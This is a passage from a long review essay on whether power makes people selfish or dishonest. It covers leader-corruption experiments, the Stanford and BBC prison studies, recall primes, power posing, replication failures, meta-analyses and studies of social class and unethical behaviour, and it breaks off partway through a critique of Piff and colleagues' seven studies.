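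### Leaders who control the money

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave leaders real control over other people's earnings. They used versions of the dictator game in which a selfish choice made the leader richer and the group as a whole poorer. They defined corruption as using power for personal gain against the common good or against accepted norms.

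Their reasoning starts with a leader who can take an amount x from a group. Each unit gives the leader l and costs the followers a larger amount f, so the total shrinks as x grows. The leader's satisfaction is

U(x) = L + l·x − c(p) · max(x − n, 0)

Here L is the money the leader starts with, n is the most that others would accept the leader taking, and c(p) is the discomfort a leader with power p feels at taking one unit more than n. Up to n, the leader gains money without discomfort. Beyond n, taking more is worthwhile only if l is greater than c(p). Bendahan and colleagues proposed that c(p) falls as power rises, because powerful people are less troubled by breaking norms. On this account, power weakens people's restraint without making them want money more.

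In the first experiment, researchers randomly chose 162 of 478 business students in Switzerland to be leaders. Each leader had either one or three followers, and either three or four ways of dividing the money. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 points while the follower lost 60. The fourth option, where available, gave the leader 150 extra points and took 180 in total from the followers. Leaders and followers sat in the same room, but nobody knew who was paired with whom.

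Leaders with one follower and three options had an estimated 39% probability of choosing an option that shrank the total. The probability was 61% with three followers and three options, 59% with one follower and four options, and 78% with three followers and four options. Leaders with more power of either kind were therefore more likely to choose such an option, and having two more followers had about the same effect as having one more option.

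The second experiment tested whether leaders would break a rule they had endorsed themselves. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all the students what a responsible leader should choose. About 81% named the default, 16% the more generous division and 3% the selfish option. The researchers announced these results to everyone and then appointed leaders. The analysis included 168 of them.

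Each leader made 15 decisions in three stages of five. All began with one follower. In the second stage, 72 randomly chosen leaders received two more followers, and in the third stage those leaders gained a fourth option, which was very selfish. The other 96 leaders had one follower and three options throughout. The payoffs in points, with 100 points worth $2, were as follows.

| Choice | One follower: leader | Follower | Group total | Three followers: leader | Each follower | Group total |
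|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 100 | 70 | 170 | 100 | 70 | 310 |
| Generous | 90 | 90 | 180 | 90 | 90 | 360 |
| Selfish | 150 | 10 | 160 | 150 | 50 | 300 |
| Very selfish (third stage only) | – | – | – | 250 | 10 | 280 |

Bendahan and colleagues then looked at the leaders who had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose the selfish option. In the second and third stages, 44 of the 94 with low power (47%) kept to that standard in every decision, compared with 13 of the 67 with high power (19%). The difference is 27 percentage points (95% interval roughly 14 to 41). Leaders earned between $35 and $98, so the stakes were considerable for students.

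Of the leaders who never received extra power, 53% broke their own standard at least once. Controlling one other person's pay, with no risk of punishment, was enough for them to do so. Extra power raised the proportion to 81%.

Most of the change came late in the game. Among leaders who gained power, the estimated probability of choosing selfishly in all five decisions was 20% in the first stage, 25% after they received more followers and 39% after they received the fourth option. The first increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), but the second was. Among the other leaders, the probability stayed at about 14%.

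The fourth option gave leaders more freedom, but it also tripled what they could gain by being selfish. Bendahan and colleagues tried to allow for this by fixing the ratio of gains to losses, so that leaders always gained 50 points for every 60 their followers lost. A leader who weighs his own gain against the followers' total loss should therefore make the same choice at every stage. But people may care more about how much each follower loses than about the total. A selfish leader can gain 50 points in the first stage by taking 60 from one person, and 150 in the third by taking 60 from each of three people. Someone who refuses the first bargain and accepts the second may have the same values throughout and be responding to the larger gain.

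Having more followers creates a similar difficulty because it spreads the harm. A leader with three followers can gain 50 points by taking 20 from each. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this and fairly compare it to embezzling public money, where each taxpayer loses very little but the total may be huge. The comparison explains why such power is dangerous, but spreading the harm also means that the experiments can't show whether leaders' consciences weakened, as the theory predicts, or whether power merely gave them better opportunities.

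The researchers had also measured the students' personalities several weeks earlier. Leaders who scored higher on honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start, but their selfishness grew about as much as other leaders' when they gained power. Bendahan and colleagues concluded that honesty did not protect leaders from corruption. But only 72 leaders gained power, so the experiment could have missed a moderate protective effect.

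Power had a stronger effect on leaders with more testosterone in their saliva. Extra power increased the growth in selfish choices among leaders with both high and low levels, but the increase was more than twice as large in the high group. Men in the sample averaged over five times as much testosterone as women, so the researchers controlled for sex, and they got similar results when they analysed men and women separately. But they only measured testosterone and did not alter it, so something else that goes with high levels could be responsible. The interaction between power and testosterone was also only modestly significant in a fairly small sample, and it needs confirmation before anyone uses it to choose leaders.

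Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2021), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, used a similar game to test whether power changes moral thinking. They randomly assigned 177 of 445 business students to be leaders, with one or three followers and three or four ways to divide the money. They also gave participants moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a fatal overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain. They used the answers to calculate how much weight each person placed on principles such as justice and the common good.

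Giurge and colleagues found that leaders with more followers relied less on moral principles in their reasoning, and reported what they call suggestive evidence that this made them more selfish. But the clearest increase in selfishness was among leaders with more options, whose reasoning did not measurably differ from that of leaders with fewer. This suggests that power does not corrupt leaders mainly by changing how they think about right and wrong. The result fits the simpler explanation that leaders with more options had more to gain.

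Kipnis, Bendahan and Giurge all tested business students, who may be unusually self-interested. MacLellan cites experiments by Cadsby and Maynes in which business and economics students were much less willing than nurses to pay into a common fund. The comparison between leaders with more and less power is still fair because power was randomly assigned, but the share of leaders who took the money might be lower in other groups.

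People under a selfish leader may also change their idea of what is acceptable. In *Normative Acceptance of Power Abuse* (2025), an experiment published in the economics journal *Kyklos*, participants formed small communities in which members could contribute to a common good, but only one member could punish the others. Participants generally agreed that it was wrong for this member to contribute too little while forcing others to contribute more. However, those who happened to be under someone who did this judged it less wrong than the others did. In terms of Bendahan's model, a leader's abuse may raise n, the amount that other people will accept, and so make further abuse easier.

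### Mock prisons

The Stanford Prison Experiment gave some participants far more control over others than any experiment in which people divide money. In August 1971, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo built a mock prison in a basement at Stanford University and randomly assigned healthy young men to be guards or prisoners. According to MacLellan, the guards forced prisoners to do push-ups, refused to let them use the toilet and made them sleep on concrete. Zimbardo had planned a two-week experiment but stopped it after six days. Textbooks presented it as a demonstration that ordinary people turn cruel when a situation gives them power.

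Even taken at face value, Zimbardo's Stanford prison experiment could not show that power leads people to mistreat others. Zimbardo ran only one prison, in which the guards influenced one another, and he had no second prison with different rules for comparison. His team reported that only about a third of the guards were hostile and arbitrary. Others were strict but fair, and some did small favours for the prisoners, although all had the same power.

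For *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), Thibault Le Texier searched the experiment's archives and interviewed 15 participants. He reported that the experimenters had given the guards precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners, and that much of the routine came from a mock prison some of Zimbardo's students had run three months earlier. The guards had not been told that they were subjects of the research, so they could think of themselves as the experimenters' assistants. On one recording, the student acting as warden urges a reluctant guard to be tougher.

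Zimbardo defended the experiment in a public statement in 2018 and in a 2020 reply written with his former collaborator Craig Haney. He maintained that the guards had received only general guidance, including a ban on physical violence, and that the warden had asked the reluctant guard to be more active, as a real warden might. He argued that the cruellest guards had invented their own humiliations, and that the experiment's central lesson, that situations strongly influence behaviour, was still valid.

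Zimbardo was probably right that nobody dictated every humiliation. But if the people in charge wanted harsh guards and said so, the guards may have acted as much to please them as because they had power over the prisoners. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that power alone makes people cruel, though it remains a disturbing example of how people behave when an authority approves of harshness.

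The British psychologists Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran a different mock prison, which the BBC filmed in 2001 and broadcast the following year. They randomly divided 15 men into guards and prisoners but did not direct the guards. The guards could not agree on how to use their authority, and several were uncomfortable having it. The prisoners grew more united, and on the sixth day some broke out and the regime collapsed. Guards and prisoners then set up a self-governing commune. When it too began to fail, a few participants planned a harsher system with themselves in charge, and the researchers ended the study early.

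Haslam and Reicher concluded from the BBC prison study that people do not slip automatically into a powerful role, but use power harshly when they identify with a group and believe in what it is doing. Zimbardo objected that the study was a poor model of a prison because the men wore microphones and knew they were on television. This objection is serious, since a guard who expects millions of viewers has good reason to restrain himself. The study was also a single case, so it can show that a powerful role doesn't always produce cruelty, but not how often it does.

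### Using power to help

Hadar, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, report evidence against the idea that power makes people selfish. They studied helpful acts that could damage the helper's reputation, to rule out kindness meant to impress others. In their first experiments, with a total of 824 participants, people in high-power roles were more likely than people in high-status roles to prevent harm or give help even if it hurt their reputation. One of these experiments also included low-power and low-status roles, and the high-power participants were more willing to help than either group.

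In another study of 150 people, Hadar and colleagues found that those who saw themselves as more powerful gave more in an anonymous dictator game, while those who saw themselves as having higher status gave less. Among 1,135 Twitter users, those with higher status were slower to speak up for others.

Most of these comparisons are between power and status, so they don't show that gaining power makes people kinder. High status may have made people more cautious, because they had a reputation to protect. The two later studies report only associations, and generous people may feel more powerful for other reasons. But the main result makes sense if powerful people need others' approval less. A manager who doesn't need to be liked is freer to take a bonus she hasn't earned or to defend an employee whom everyone else has turned against.

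Li and colleagues cite work by Tost and Johnson in which people who held structural power in a cooperative setting felt more responsible for their subordinates and more solidarity with them. Merely feeling powerful did not have this effect. They also cite experiments by Handgraaf and others in which people with more power kept more for themselves, unless the recipients were completely powerless, in which case a wish to help made the powerholders less selfish. But in Bendahan's study, followers had no say in how leaders divided the money, and most of the leaders with high power still took from them.

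## Do the laboratory findings hold up?

Most of the experiments on power and empathy, and several of those on dishonesty, changed people's sense of power without giving them control over anything. When researchers repeated such experiments with more participants, the effects usually shrank or disappeared. Yet meta-analyses covering hundreds of studies report that people with more power behave differently from people with less. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because meta-analyses can include people who hold real positions of power, and because small studies with striking results are easier to publish.

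### What a recall prime changes

The recall prime should work by reviving a feeling of power. A woman who writes about the summer she ran a children's camp should feel in charge again for a few minutes and act accordingly. But the task may affect her in other ways. Running the camp was probably more enjoyable than taking orders there, so people who recall having power may end up in a better mood than people who recall lacking it. If she is then asked whether it is acceptable to break a speed limit, she may guess which answer the experimenter expects and give it. She may also judge how powerful she is by how quickly the memory came to her, regardless of what happened at the camp.

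Mood is the hardest of these to rule out, because feeling good may be part of what power does to people. But researchers could test for it by asking some participants to recall a pleasant memory unrelated to power. If that had the same effect, the experiment would be about mood.

Experimenters usually check that the prime worked by asking participants to rate their power, but participants are often rating how they felt during the event they recalled. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues asked people how powerful they had felt in the incident they described in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (2017). In three experiments, those who recalled having power gave much higher ratings than those who recalled lacking it (d between 2.1 and 3.2). The ratings show that participants followed the instructions, but not that they still felt powerful when they began the next task.

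Even when raters see power in an essay, writing it may not have made the writer feel powerful. In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015) had 36 students write about having power over someone and 37 write about an ordinary encounter from the day before. Two raters who didn't know the hypothesis scored the power in the first group's essays at 5.43 out of 8 on average, compared with 1.25 for the others. But the students' own ratings of how much they had felt in charge hardly differed, averaging 3.53 and 3.27 out of 5 (d = 0.22, interval −0.24 to 0.68). With another 70 students, the same instructions produced a clear difference in these ratings (d = 0.77). The samples were small enough that chance could explain the discrepancy.

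Physical manipulations have a similar problem. In *How vertical elevation affects self-other integration*, Van der Weiden, Pril and colleagues (2021) tested pairs of students, with one student in each pair seated on a 40 cm platform. Each student pressed a key when a circle of their own colour appeared on a shared screen. People usually respond more slowly when their colour appears at their partner's end of the screen, which suggests they are keeping track of the partner's part in the task. In two earlier sets of data, students in the lower seats slowed down by 13 to 16 milliseconds and those in the higher seats did not slow down. A new experiment with 100 students gave the same result. Those in the higher seats also felt more powerful, but how powerful they felt did not account for the difference in speed. The student on the platform also sat behind the other and could see both pairs of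 hands, so something about the seating other than power may have caused the effect.

### Comparing the powerful with the powerless

Many experiments compare people who recall having power with people who recall lacking it, without a neutral comparison group. If the first group scores lower on a test of perspective-taking, researchers can't tell whether power lowered its scores, powerlessness raised the other group's, or both.

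| Recalled power | Neutral group | Recalled lacking power | Correct conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 7 | Having power lowers perspective-taking |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | Lacking power raises it |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | Both happen |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | Having power and lacking it both lower perspective-taking |

In the first three rows, the powerful score 5 and the powerless score 7, so an experimenter without a neutral group couldn't tell the rows apart. But only the first and third support the claim that power makes people less considerate. In the last row, the powerful and the powerless have the same score, so the experimenter would wrongly conclude that power makes no difference.

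Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 studies from 153 articles that compared different levels of power. Of these, 257 (64.4%) compared only high and low power, and just 68 (17%) compared both with a control group. The other 74 compared one level of power with a control group, and all but three of those used high power. Among the studies that compared only high and low power, 52.5% attributed the result to having power and 6.2% to lacking it, although their designs could not support either conclusion without a control group.

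Schaerer and colleagues argue that having power and lacking it may sometimes have the same effect, because people on both sides of an unequal relationship tend to think about what they can get out of it. In their two experiments, people with low power took less action than people with high power, but both groups were equally inclined to treat others as objects. A researcher who assumes that powerlessness is simply the opposite of power would have predicted only the first result.

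People in a neutral group may still have feelings about power. Someone who writes about yesterday may have spent it giving or taking orders, and most people probably feel at least moderately in control of an ordinary day. Lammers and colleagues had a control group of 55 people in their first experiment, though they left it out of their main analysis. Its average confidence was roughly midway between that of people who had recalled having power and that of people who had recalled lacking it, as in the third row of the table. Writing about having power and writing about lacking it may therefore both have affected confidence.

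### Repeating other effects of power

Many Labs 3 found almost no effect of the recall prime on perspective-taking, and attempts to replicate the prime's other reported effects have also been disappointing. Burgmer and Englich reported that people who recalled having power did much better at golf putting (d = 0.71) and darts (d = 0.73). The confidence interval for golf ran from 0.03 to 1.38, so the data were compatible with anything from a trivial improvement to an enormous one.

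Cusack and colleagues followed the golf procedure as closely as they could. Each student took eight putts from 150 cm and was promised a sweet for each success. Students who had recalled power made 4.25 putts on average and the others made 4.05 (d = 0.12). These students were better at the task than the German ones, so the researchers wondered whether the task had been too easy and doubled the distance for a second group. In that group, students who had recalled power averaged 2.31 putts and the others 1.71, a larger difference (d = 0.39, interval −0.10 to 0.86).

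They then ran two experiments online, so that no experimenter hoping for a certain result could encourage one group more than the other. People traced a drawing while seeing their movements inverted, as in a mirror. Across all four experiments, with 603 participants, the effect was d = 0.09 (interval −0.07 to 0.22). Adding the 82 participants in the original experiments gives d = 0.19, with an interval that only just excludes zero. A small benefit is therefore possible, but differences in performance were unrelated to how much the prime had changed people's ratings of their power, so any benefit may not be due to power.

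Theories of power disagree even about the direction of its effect on self-control. Some imply that feeling powerful makes people more impulsive, and others imply that it helps them pursue long-term goals. Heller and Ullrich (2017) concluded in *Does Power Increase Self-Control?* that the recall prime may be unable to resolve this disagreement.

Researchers often interpret a failed replication of their work differently from the people who ran it. In 2019, Mayiwar and Lai repeated a study by Lammers, Stoker and Stapel that distinguished power over other people from personal power (independence from others). The original study had reported that the two have opposite effects on stereotyping but similar effects on people's readiness to act. In a reply, *Social and Personal Power*, the original researchers maintained that the new results largely supported theirs. They attributed the weaker effect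 on stereotyping to an unreliable measure, and the missing effect on readiness to act to a change in the instructions. Both explanations are possible, but they would need to be tested in a new experiment, because researchers can find some difference in procedure after almost any failed replication.

### Power posing

The most famous dispute concerns "power posing", in which people adopt an expansive posture, such as standing with their legs apart and their hands on their hips. In a 2010 study of 42 people, Carney, Cuddy and Yap reported that those who held such poses for two minutes felt more powerful, took more financial risks, and had more testosterone and less of the stress hormone cortisol. Cuddy's TED talk on the subject attracted tens of millions of views (Fortune, 2016). The three researchers later worked with two colleagues on a study of whether expansive postures also make people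 steal and cheat.

Ranehill and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Robustness of Power Posing*, tested 200 people. A computer gave the instructions, so the experimenter didn't know which pose each person had held. People who held expansive poses felt more powerful than those who held contracted ones (d = 0.34), but they didn't take more risks (d = −0.18). Their testosterone (d = −0.20) and cortisol (d = −0.16) didn't differ reliably from the other group's. The estimates for risk-taking and testosterone were in the opposite direction from the original findings.

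Ranehill and colleagues had participants hold each pose for three minutes instead of one. Discomfort could have cancelled the benefit, but the results were similar among people who said they had been comfortable. The researchers also looked at the results from their first 100 participants before deciding to test another 100. This makes false positives more likely, so it can't explain why the effects on hormones and risk-taking did not appear, but it slightly weakens the evidence that the poses made people feel powerful.

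A later study of 570 students, which PsyPost reported, also found that the poses made people feel more powerful but did not affect how they took risks, thought abstractly or negotiated. By then, Dana Carney, the first author of the 2010 paper, had written that she no longer believed the effects were real, in a statement that Decision Science News' *Power pose co-author* reproduced in September 2016. Critics of the research had also pointed to small samples and likely selective reporting, according to FORRT's *Power Posing*.

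Cuddy still defends the research and lists several reviews and meta-analyses in its support, most by people with no connection to her. The largest of these meta-analyses to look separately at feelings, behaviour and hormones, by Robert Körner and his colleagues, covered 88 studies with 9,779 participants. They found an overall effect of g = 0.35 (interval 0.28 to 0.42), according to Neuroscience News' *If You Stand Like Superman or Wonder Woman, Would You Feel Stronger?* Hedges' g is d with a small correction for sample size. Posture affected how people described themselves but not their hormones. It also appeared to affect behaviour, but that result may have been due to publication bias or a few extreme results.

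The effects were noticeably larger when researchers did not disguise the study's purpose, and when the same people tried both kinds of pose. In both cases participants can more easily guess what the experimenter expects, so guessing may explain part of the effect on feelings as well. Few of the studies included people in an ordinary posture, so the effect may come from slumping making people feel worse rather than from expansive poses making them feel better. Körner and Schütz conclude that the known effects are limited to subjective experience. This counts against any theory in which a brief feeling of power is enough to change conduct markedly.

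### When remembering is difficult

Lammers and colleagues offer a testable defence of the recall prime. In a 1991 experiment that they cite, people listed either 6 or 12 examples of their own assertive behaviour. Those who listed 12 rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because they had struggled to think of so many. Similarly, people who have to search hard for a memory of having power may conclude that they have little. The prime would then have no effect or the opposite effect, and a replication could fail if its participants found the task harder than the original participants did.

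Lammers and colleagues ran four experiments with American participants recruited online. In one, 146 people wrote about a time when they had or lacked power, then imagined that their landlord had asked them to move out as soon as possible. They chose when to leave on a scale from 1 (today) to 10 (in four months). Which kind of memory they wrote about made no reliable difference overall (p = 0.49). Among people who had found the recall task easy (one standard deviation above the average for ease), those who recalled having power chose to leave 1.65 points later than those who recalled lacking it. Among people one standard deviation below the average, those who recalled having power chose to leave 1.05 points sooner, though chance could explain this reversal (p = 0.10).

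Another experiment asked 100 people to rate how acceptable it would be to break the speed limit when late for an appointment, a scenario from the 2010 study of hypocrisy. Power again had no reliable overall effect (p = 0.28). Among people who found recall easy, those who recalled having power were 1.34 points more tolerant of speeding on a seven-point scale than those who recalled lacking it. The difference vanished or tended to reverse when recall was difficult.

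People who easily remember having power may have held more of it, or may be more confident. Lammers and colleagues therefore manipulated ease in their last experiment by asking 202 people for either two or eight memories. They report that ease again influenced the effect of power on confidence. But the people asked for eight memories also wrote for more than twice as long, so they may have been tired or bored.

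Most participants in the speeding and landlord experiments didn't find the recall task hard, rating its ease at about 5.1 and 5.4 out of 7 on average, yet neither experiment found a reliable overall effect. If these results are typical, the defence implies that the prime works only on people who find recall unusually easy, and researchers who repeat an experiment with an ordinary sample should expect to find little effect. For ease of recall to explain the result of Many Labs 3, the prime would have to have affected almost equal numbers of people in opposite directions, in sample after sample. Researchers could check this by asking participants in a large replication how easily the memory came to them.

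### Replications of social priming

The recall prime is a form of social priming, which rests on the idea that a passing reminder of a concept can change what people do. In one well-known experiment, people did 13% better on a trivia test after thinking about professors than after thinking about football hooligans. In another, people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age.

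Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 close replications of 49 social priming findings. The effect was smaller than in the original study in 94% of the replications, and only 12 (17%) found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. All 12 were among the 18 attempts that involved at least one of the original researchers. Those 18 averaged d = 0.40 (interval 0.23 to 0.58). The 52 attempts by independent teams averaged d = 0.002 (interval −0.03 to 0.03), and none succeeded, although about one would be expected to succeed by chance alone.

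The original researchers may know details of the procedure that the published description leaves out. They also have more reason to want a positive result, and may consciously or unconsciously make choices that favour one. Mac Giolla and colleagues agree with the psychologist Daniel Simons, who argued that an effect adds little to knowledge if it appears only for its discoverers, under conditions they cannot specify.

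By contrast, *Priming Behavior* (Dai et al., 2023), a meta-analysis of the same field, found a moderate effect that remained after several statistical adjustments for publication bias. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that the adjustments depend on things nobody knows, such as how many researchers tried several analyses and reported the one that worked. Their argument is persuasive because a direct replication does not require guessing how many failed studies are missing.

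How far this applies to experiments on power depends on their method. Searching a grid for hidden words about power is a typical social prime, so its results deserve little confidence until an independent team has reproduced them. A recall prime is less subtle, because participants spend several minutes deliberately recalling an event from their own lives. Giving participants real control over another person's pay isn't priming, and the review gives no reason to doubt experiments that do this.

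### What the meta-analyses found

The largest meta-analysis of power is *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (2025), in which Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues pooled 1,712 effects from 813 samples with 269,534 people. They found good support for the theory that power turns people's attention towards rewards and makes them act more freely, while a lack of power makes them wary. Power was more strongly related to seeking rewards than to avoiding threats, and its indirect effects on behaviour came mainly through emotion rather than attention or thought.

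The theory predicts only the direction of each relationship, so weak associations can support it as well as strong ones. It also doesn't predict that power generally makes people worse. According to *Why power makes people bolder*, a W. P. Carey School of Business article about the research, Sabey found that power was associated with helping others and speaking up as well as with aggression and sexual harassment. The importance of emotion also complicates the objection that recall primes work through mood. If power normally affects behaviour by making people feel good, controlling for mood would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure.

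*Power Approach-Inhibition Behavior Theory* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) is a meta-analysis, published in Chinese, that focused on behaviour. It pooled 261 effects from 154 papers and reported them as correlations, corrected for unreliable measurement. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Behaviour | Effects | Correlation with power | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socially acceptable goal-seeking, such as speaking up or innovating | 113 | 0.21 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
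| Harmful goal-seeking, such as dishonesty, aggression or corruption | 80 | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| Attending to others, such as helping, donating or trusting | 41 | −0.07 | −0.15 to 0.00 |
| Withdrawal, such as silence or giving way | 27 | −0.24 | −0.32 to −0.16 |

A correlation of 0.19 means that power accounts for less than 4% of the variation in harmful behaviour. If half of a group had high power and half had low power, this correlation would correspond to a d of about 0.4. Power had almost the same relationship with speaking up as with misconduct, so these results suggest that it makes people more active in both good and bad ways. Its relationship with prosocial behaviour was weak and not statistically significant.

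Wei and Jiao separated people's sense of power from the actual power of their position. The correlation with goal-seeking behaviour was 0.23 for the sense of power and 0.09 for actual power. But their measures of the sense of power included recall primes, word searches and role-playing as well as questionnaires, so their figures don't show how much of the relationship comes from experiments. In a survey, the causation could run the other way, since an employee who speaks up and gets results has reason to feel powerful. A confident person might also rate both his influence and his initiative highly.

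Wei and Jiao checked for publication bias by looking at whether the effects were spread evenly around their average, since missing small studies with weak results would make the spread lopsided. They also calculated how many unseen studies with no effect would have to exist before each result lost statistical significance. For harmful behaviour the number was 6,971, so the whole relationship is unlikely to be an artefact. But it could still be much weaker than the published studies suggest, and this number doesn't measure how much weaker. Where a result failed this test, they used a method that estimates the missing studies and adds them back.

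In *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, Zhu, He and Sun (2024) pooled 106 effects from experiments only, covering 14,871 people, and found no significant effect of temporary power on helping, donating, cooperating and similar behaviour. Recall primes had an average effect of g = −0.03 (interval −0.23 to 0.17), where a negative value means people with high power were less helpful. Assigned roles and similar manipulations averaged −0.10 (interval −0.35 to 0.15). All the experiments compared high power with low power, so these figures would not show a change that both caused equally.

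A third of the effects came from unpublished work, mostly theses. These averaged −0.16, slightly further toward selfishness than the −0.03 average for published work, but the difference was not significant. Publication bias therefore doesn't seem to have created a false impression that power makes people selfish.

Although the average effect is near zero, individual results ranged from −2.20 to 1.89, and part of the variation depended on whether other people could see what participants did. People with high power were more helpful than people with low power when others could see their behaviour (g = 0.75), but tended to be less helpful when others could not (g = −0.37, interval −0.76 to 0.02). That would fit the idea that powerful people help when it benefits their reputation, but the evidence for it is weak. Only ten effects concern visible behaviour, and four of them seem to come from two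 experiments counted twice, once from a thesis and once from the published article, since the groups match in size and in the proportion of women.

Zhu and colleagues' list of results also contains about 20 negative effects that fall outside their own confidence intervals. For example, one effect is listed as −0.88 with an interval from 0.62 to 1.14. The researchers most likely reversed the signs of some effects, so that a negative value always meant less helpfulness, but forgot to reverse the intervals. If so, the average is correct. If the signs are wrong instead, correcting them would raise the simple average by about 0.2, which would suggest that power makes people slightly more helpful. Either way, the experiments don't show a general decline in helpfulness.

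### How both kinds of evidence can be accurate

Suppose that power really has a small effect, d = 0.1, and that many teams test it with 20 people in each group. The standard error of each estimate, a measure of how much it would vary from one sample to another, is about

√(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.32

so a team needs to find a d of at least 1.96 × 0.32 ≈ 0.62 to get a statistically significant result. About 5% of the teams will do so by luck. If journals publish only those studies, the published effects will average about 0.75. A meta-analysis of them will give that figure without making any error of arithmetic, and a replication with thousands of people will correctly find 0.1.

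Small studies are common in psychology. *What Meta-Analyses Reveal about the Replicability of Psychological Research* (Stanley, Carter and Doucouliagos, 2017) examined 12,065 effects from 200 meta-analyses. The typical study had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect it tested for, and about 8% of studies met the conventional standard of an 80% chance.

The disagreement has other causes besides publication bias. A meta-analysis of power can combine studies of chief executives' decisions with studies in which students write an essay about having power, and the average effect across all of them may not hold for the essay studies. A meta-analysis can also support a broad theory even when one of the theory's best-known findings is false. For example, people with power may generally feel happier and speak up more, even if recalling power has no effect on whether they notice that a friend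 would miss the sarcasm in an email.

Culture may matter too. Wei and Jiao found that the sense of power was more strongly related to goal-seeking in countries where people more readily accept inequality. By their estimate, the correlation would be about 0.16 higher in China than in the United States. This might explain why some effects are hard to find in American replications, but not why earlier American studies found large ones.

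A weak prime may also have an effect too small for most studies to detect. The expansive poses in Ranehill's study raised people's sense of power by 0.34 standard deviations. If Wei and Jiao's correlation of 0.23 between the sense of power and goal-seeking behaviour were entirely causal, behaviour should have changed by about

0.34 × 0.23 ≈ 0.08

standard deviations. Detecting a difference that small with 80% probability would take roughly 4,900 people, far more than the 200 in that study or the 2,969 in Many Labs 3. Failed replications therefore rule out the large effects that made these experiments famous, but they can't rule out the tiny ones that a few minutes of feeling powerful might plausibly produce.

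## Are richer people less ethical?

People can be rich or poor all their lives, while a recall prime lasts only a few minutes, so studies of social class seem to offer evidence about power that short experiments can't. Psychologists have often used them this way. For example, *How generalizable is the inverse relationship between social class and emotion perception?* (Deveney, Chen and colleagues) describes a theory that powerful people are less motivated to pay attention to social cues, and cites as support earlier findings that people of higher social class were worse at recognising emotions.

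The best-known studies on this question reported that people of higher social class are more likely to lie, cheat and break traffic laws. Larger studies have mostly failed to confirm this, and across hundreds of studies, people of higher class are slightly more helpful than others.

Social class is a person's rank in society by wealth, education and occupational prestige. It often goes with power, since managers usually earn more than the people they manage. But wealth isn't the same as power, and a surgeon's income doesn't show how many people she can dismiss. Class also comes with differences in schooling and stress that are unrelated to power over others. Trautmann, van de Kuilen and Zeckhauser found in *Social Class and (Un)Ethical Behavior* that, in a large Dutch sample, the relationship between class and ethical behaviour depended on whether class was defined by wealth, education or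 something else.

### Seven studies of class and dishonesty

*Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012) reports seven studies in which people of higher social class behaved less ethically. One of the researchers, Dacher Keltner, had also helped develop the approach-inhibition theory of power. The team reasoned that people with more money depend less on others, so they put their own interests first and come to see greed as good. This is close to the idea that powerful people behave worse because they need others less.

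In the first study, observers watched 274 cars at a four-way junction in the San Francisco Bay Area, where every driver had to stop and wait for a turn. They rated each car's status from 1 to 5 by its make, age and appearance, and recorded whether the driver cut in front of another car. In the second study, a member of the research team waited at a marked crossing, and an observer recorded whether each of 152 drivers gave way, as California law required.

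| Status of car | Cut off another car | Cut off the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 2 of 26 (8%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 2 | 2 of 33 (6%) | 8 of 28 (29%) |
| 3 | 15 of 114 (13%) | 19 of 61 (31%) |
| 4 | 7 of 74 (9%) | 20 of 45 (44%) |
| 5 (highest) | 8 of 27 (30%) | 6 of 13 (46%) |

Both trends were statistically significant, but the first depended heavily on eight drivers in the top category. Among the other 247 cars, there was little sign that drivers of higher-status cars cut in more often. The same observers judged both the car and the driving, and although they didn't know the hypothesis, they may have guessed it. A car is also only a rough guide to its owner's wealth. Drivers of cheap cars can ignore a pedestrian as easily as drivers of expensive ones, so neither study compared people with different amounts of power over others.

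In the fourth study, which took place in a laboratory, Piff and colleagues randomly assigned 129 students to compare themselves with people at the very bottom or the very top of American society, so that the first group would feel they ranked higher. The experimenter later showed each student a jar of sweets, said they were for children in a nearby laboratory but that the student could take some, and left the student alone with the jar for about 30 seconds. Students who had compared themselves with the worst-off reported taking 1.17 sweets on average, and the others 0.60 (d = 0.57).

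The researchers assigned the comparisons at random, so the students' upbringing can't easily explain the difference. But the comparisons didn't make anyone richer, and taking a sweet that someone has offered is a mild offence at most. The study also had no neutral group, so the difference may have arisen because thinking about the very rich made the other students more restrained.

The remaining studies used questionnaires and computer tasks. In one, 105 students rated how likely they would be to do things such as keep extra change a shop gave them by mistake. In another, 108 adults imagined hiring someone for a job that the company would abolish in six months. Their stated chance of telling the candidate the truth fell by about 4.6 percentage points for each step higher they placed themselves on a ten-rung social ladder. Another 195 people reported their total from five rolls of a computerised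 die, which the researchers had secretly fixed to add up to 12. People who ranked themselves higher exaggerated more, though only 31 participants exaggerated at all.

In the last study, 90 people rated how likely they would be to take bribes, overcharge customers or do other dishonest things at work. People of higher class rated themselves more likely to do so, but among participants who had first listed three benefits of greed, people of lower class were just as willing. Piff and colleagues concluded that the classes differ in their attitudes to greed, not in their capacity for wrongdoing.

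### Too many successes

Seven successes out of seven look convincing, but the psychologist Gregory Francis argued in a letter to the journal that they were too good to be true. The science blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Rich People May Not Be So Unethical*, summarises his argument. The studies were fairly small and most of the results were only just significant. Even if the effect was real and as large as reported, each study had only about a 50% to 88% chance of detecting it. Francis calculated that all seven would succeed only about 2% of the time. Seven studies with a 57% chance each would give the same answer:

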